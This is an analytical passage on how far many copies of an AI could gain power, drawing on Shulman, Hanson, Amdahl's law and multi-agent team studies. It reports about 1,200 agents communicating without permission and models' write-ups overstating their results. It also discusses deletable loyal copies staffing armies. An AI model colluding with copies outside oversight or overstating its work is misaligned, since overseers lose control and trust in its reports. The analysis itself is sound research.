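Sotala starts from a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. When a large group works for something that everyone in it will enjoy, one member's contribution makes almost no difference, so a selfish member leaves the work to the others. Sotala supposes that designers could build a mind without self-interest and then copy it. The copies would all have the same goals, and losing one copy would hardly matter to those goals. None would have a reason to shirk, so nobody would need to watch for shirkers. Copies should also understand each other better than people do, because they start with the same concepts, whereas people often attach different concepts to the same word.

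Muehlhauser and Salamon called a group of AI copies a "copy clan" in their 2012 paper. If its work can be split up, a copy clan could spend a hundredfold increase in income on a hundred times as many working hours in a day, which a person can't do. It could then invest what it earned in developing better AI.

Uploads are a harder case because they would inherit human self-interest. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related uploads whose members accept their own deletion for the sake of the group. Some people might already accept this on philosophical grounds. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might consider being deleted and replaced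 by a copy saved the night before no worse than forgetting what had happened since.

Deletion would also keep the copies loyal. An owner could test one saved mind exhaustively, start any number of copies from it, and delete each one before its experiences changed its values. Shulman imagines billions of copies of a few saved minds staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. In a war, such a group could accept retaliation that destroyed 90 per cent of its members, because it could replace them as soon as it had new hardware.

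Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that members of a group can want exactly the same thing and still coordinate badly. Shared values are also hard to maintain. Copies that adapt to different jobs may drift apart in their values, and an owner who prevents this by repeatedly restarting from one saved mind loses what the other copies learned. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a copy specialised in it. Hanson adds that uploads could get most of the same gains from property, contracts and trade. For example, an upload could agree before copying itself that each copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

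Shulman's arrangement is ordinary practice for current models, since every session starts from the same weights and ends when its work is done. Hanson's objection about lost learning also applies to them. Identical weights don't guarantee identical goals, since two sessions may be working for rival companies. METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated without permission. This is evidence that large numbers of copies can coordinate without anyone arranging it, but not that they do so efficiently.

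### How much of the work can be split

Even copies that cooperate perfectly can't finish a job faster than its steps allow. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science for the gain from adding processors:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here n is the number of copies, f is the share of the work they can split among themselves, and S is how many times faster they finish than one copy would. Suppose one copy would need 1,000 hours for a project and 95 per cent of the work can be split. A thousand copies would finish that 950-hour share in just under one hour. The other 50 hours consist of steps that must follow one another, so the project would take about 51 hours, only about 20 times faster than with one copy. Using a million copies instead would save less than one more hour.

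| Share of the work that can be split | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9 per cent | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 999 |

Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many projects a population of copies can work on. Sotala mentions a reply to the law by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors usually take on larger problems instead of solving the old ones faster. An owner with a thousand separate projects can give one to each copy and get a thousand times as much work done in the same 1,000 hours. If power comes from many separate jobs, such as writing software for thousands of customers, it should grow roughly in line with the number of copies until there are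 no more customers to serve.

If power comes from being first to finish something, such as the next generation of AI, the sequential steps matter much more. Running each copy ten times as fast would cut the 50 hours to five, which adding more copies would not do. Amodei's estimate of millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed is therefore a stronger claim than an estimate of the same number at human speed, even after allowing for the extra work each fast instance does.

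Some steps are sequential because of the problem itself. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples such as cellular automata, grids of cells whose next state depends on their present one. Finding the thousandth state generally requires working out the 999 before it. Other steps have to wait for a person. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the parts of a task that are new to an AI as the sequential part of Amdahl's law, because a human has to think them through and extra agents don't speed that up. A truly human-level AI could do this thinking itself, though still one step at a time.

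Physical work also limits how much extra copies can speed up a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a test in which Anthropic's models designed small proteins that latch onto a target, as many drugs do. Engineers have historically taken months to design one for each target. In one version of the test, the models had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of H100 time, equivalent to 260 chips running throughout. A laboratory still has to make a protein to find out whether it works. Suppose, with invented figures, that design used to take four months and laboratory work two. Finishing the design in two days would make the whole project about three times faster, and a million more copies could save at most those two days. The copies could design proteins for a thousand other targets, but testing them would require laboratories for a thousand projects.

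### What coordination costs

Amdahl's law assumes that dividing the work costs nothing. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term E for the efficiency with which agents work together, so that n agents count as only nE:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/(nE))

If E is 0.1 and 95 per cent of the work can be split, ten copies are no faster than one, but a thousand copies are 17 times faster. In this formula, a large enough population can make up for very poor coordination only because E stays the same however many agents there are. E seems unlikely to stay the same in practice, because five agents have ten pairs that might need to talk to each other, while a thousand have 499,500.

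Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured these losses in teams of up to five identical agents. Each team was given 20 small programming tasks. In one version 18 tasks were independent, and in another 16 depended on each other. The median team was 1.36 times as fast as one agent when the experimenters assigned the tasks in advance, but only 0.88 times as fast when agents chose their own. Agents choosing their own tasks overwrote each other's files and started on tasks before the earlier parts they needed existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

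Teams also used much more computing power. On the mostly sequential tasks, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. With assigned work, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell significantly short of Amdahl's limit, but teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Better models might therefore lose less speed to coordination.

A larger comparison looked at the quality of the results instead of speed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models on six sets of tasks, comparing single agents with four ways of organising a team. There were 260 combinations in all. Averaged over all of them, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but this average hides enormous differences:

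| Tasks | Success of a single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 per cent | 63 per cent | at least 55 per cent |
| Finding information on the web | 32 per cent | 35 per cent | about 21 per cent |
| Fixing software | 52 per cent | 51 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57 per cent | 35 per cent | 17 per cent |

In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, so teams invented work to share out. One agent would look up a recipe that was available instantly, while another checked an inventory that everyone could see. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

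These results damage premise 5 less than they appear to, because Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total budget as a single agent, so each member of a team of four had fewer steps. That is the right comparison for someone with a fixed amount of computing power, but in an overhang the owner has spare hardware, and each extra copy comes with its own budget. Their teams also had at most four members.

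### A hundred attempts at the same problem

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, came closer to the conditions of an overhang by letting the budget grow to 100 agents. They used 12 long tasks, including writing fast programs for accelerators, formalising a mathematical proof and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each agent had 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. The 100 agents worked alone, in ten teams of ten or, on four of the tasks, as one team of 100. Team members could read and post notes on a shared forum.

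Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where it competed, by 8 to 30 per cent. The team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four. Wang and colleagues ran each large team only one to five times, so the exact size at which performance starts to decline is uncertain, but the small teams' advantage over the large ones is clear.

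A small team is useful because its members can build on each other's discoveries. On one task, a team of ten scored 79 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69. In another run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. In a larger team, copying each other's solutions makes the agents settle on one too early.

Teams of agents did worse on the three tasks that Wang and colleagues report when a manager assigned all the work. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that assigned work went faster, but their programming tasks came as a list of known parts, which somebody could divide up before the start. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, nobody knew in advance which approach would work, and agents had to wait for the manager to pass on what others had found.

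Separate attempts help because some turn out better than others, and the owner can keep the best. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is about 2.5 for 100 attempts, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. If the average score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, the best of 100 attempts scores about 75, the best of 1,000 about 82 and the best of a million about 99. Ten thousand times as many copies therefore add 24 points. That could be decisive if only a score above 95 is any use, but it is far less than the number of copies suggests.

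More copies can sometimes make up for a weaker model. For the price of five agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading closed model at the time, Wang and colleagues could run several teams of a model with 27 billion parameters. Those teams beat the Sol agents on four of the eight tasks compared. Many copies of a good open-weight model might therefore match a few copies of a better closed one, at least where a program can identify the best answer.

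### Searches and inventions

Searching a large database suits a large number of copies because each can take a different part and they hardly need to communicate. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. That is about 20,000 hours of work, which would have taken one agent more than two years.

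Critics dispute the novelty of the discovery, though not the number of agents. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considers it essentially the same finding as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He does not allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them.

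If Mestre is right about the guidance, the 950 copies did the reading while people supplied the idea of what to look for. More copies would have finished the reading sooner but might not have come up with the idea. They also couldn't have worked out what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October and presumably needs experiments.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training AI as good as one that people had recently developed. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent, although each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

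This tested how inventive a model is, not how much a large population of copies could do. A thousand attempts might include a much better one, and the owner could measure the gain from each. But each attempt costs thousands of dollars, so a thousand would cost millions, mostly for experiments rather than for running the copies. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, so the owner would have to check the experiments, not just read the reports, to find the best attempt.

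Checking is harder still when no single number measures success. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers judged the agents' work and rejected it both times. A thousand such attempts would have needed a thousand expert judgements, and the judging would soon have become the slowest part of the project.

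Copies could judge each other's work, but copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Suppose that a reviewer misses a certain kind of mistake one time in five. If ten reviewers miss it independently, all ten do so about once in ten million cases. If they all miss it for the same reason, ten reviewers are no better than one. Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. For n judges who average their scores, a standard formula gives the number of fully independent judges who would be as accurate:

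n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between two judges' errors ranges from 0 when the errors are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. If the correlation between any two copies is only 0.1, a thousand copies together are about as accurate as ten independent judges, and a million copies are hardly better. An owner who wants more reliable judgements would gain more from adding a few people or a differently trained model than from adding another million copies.
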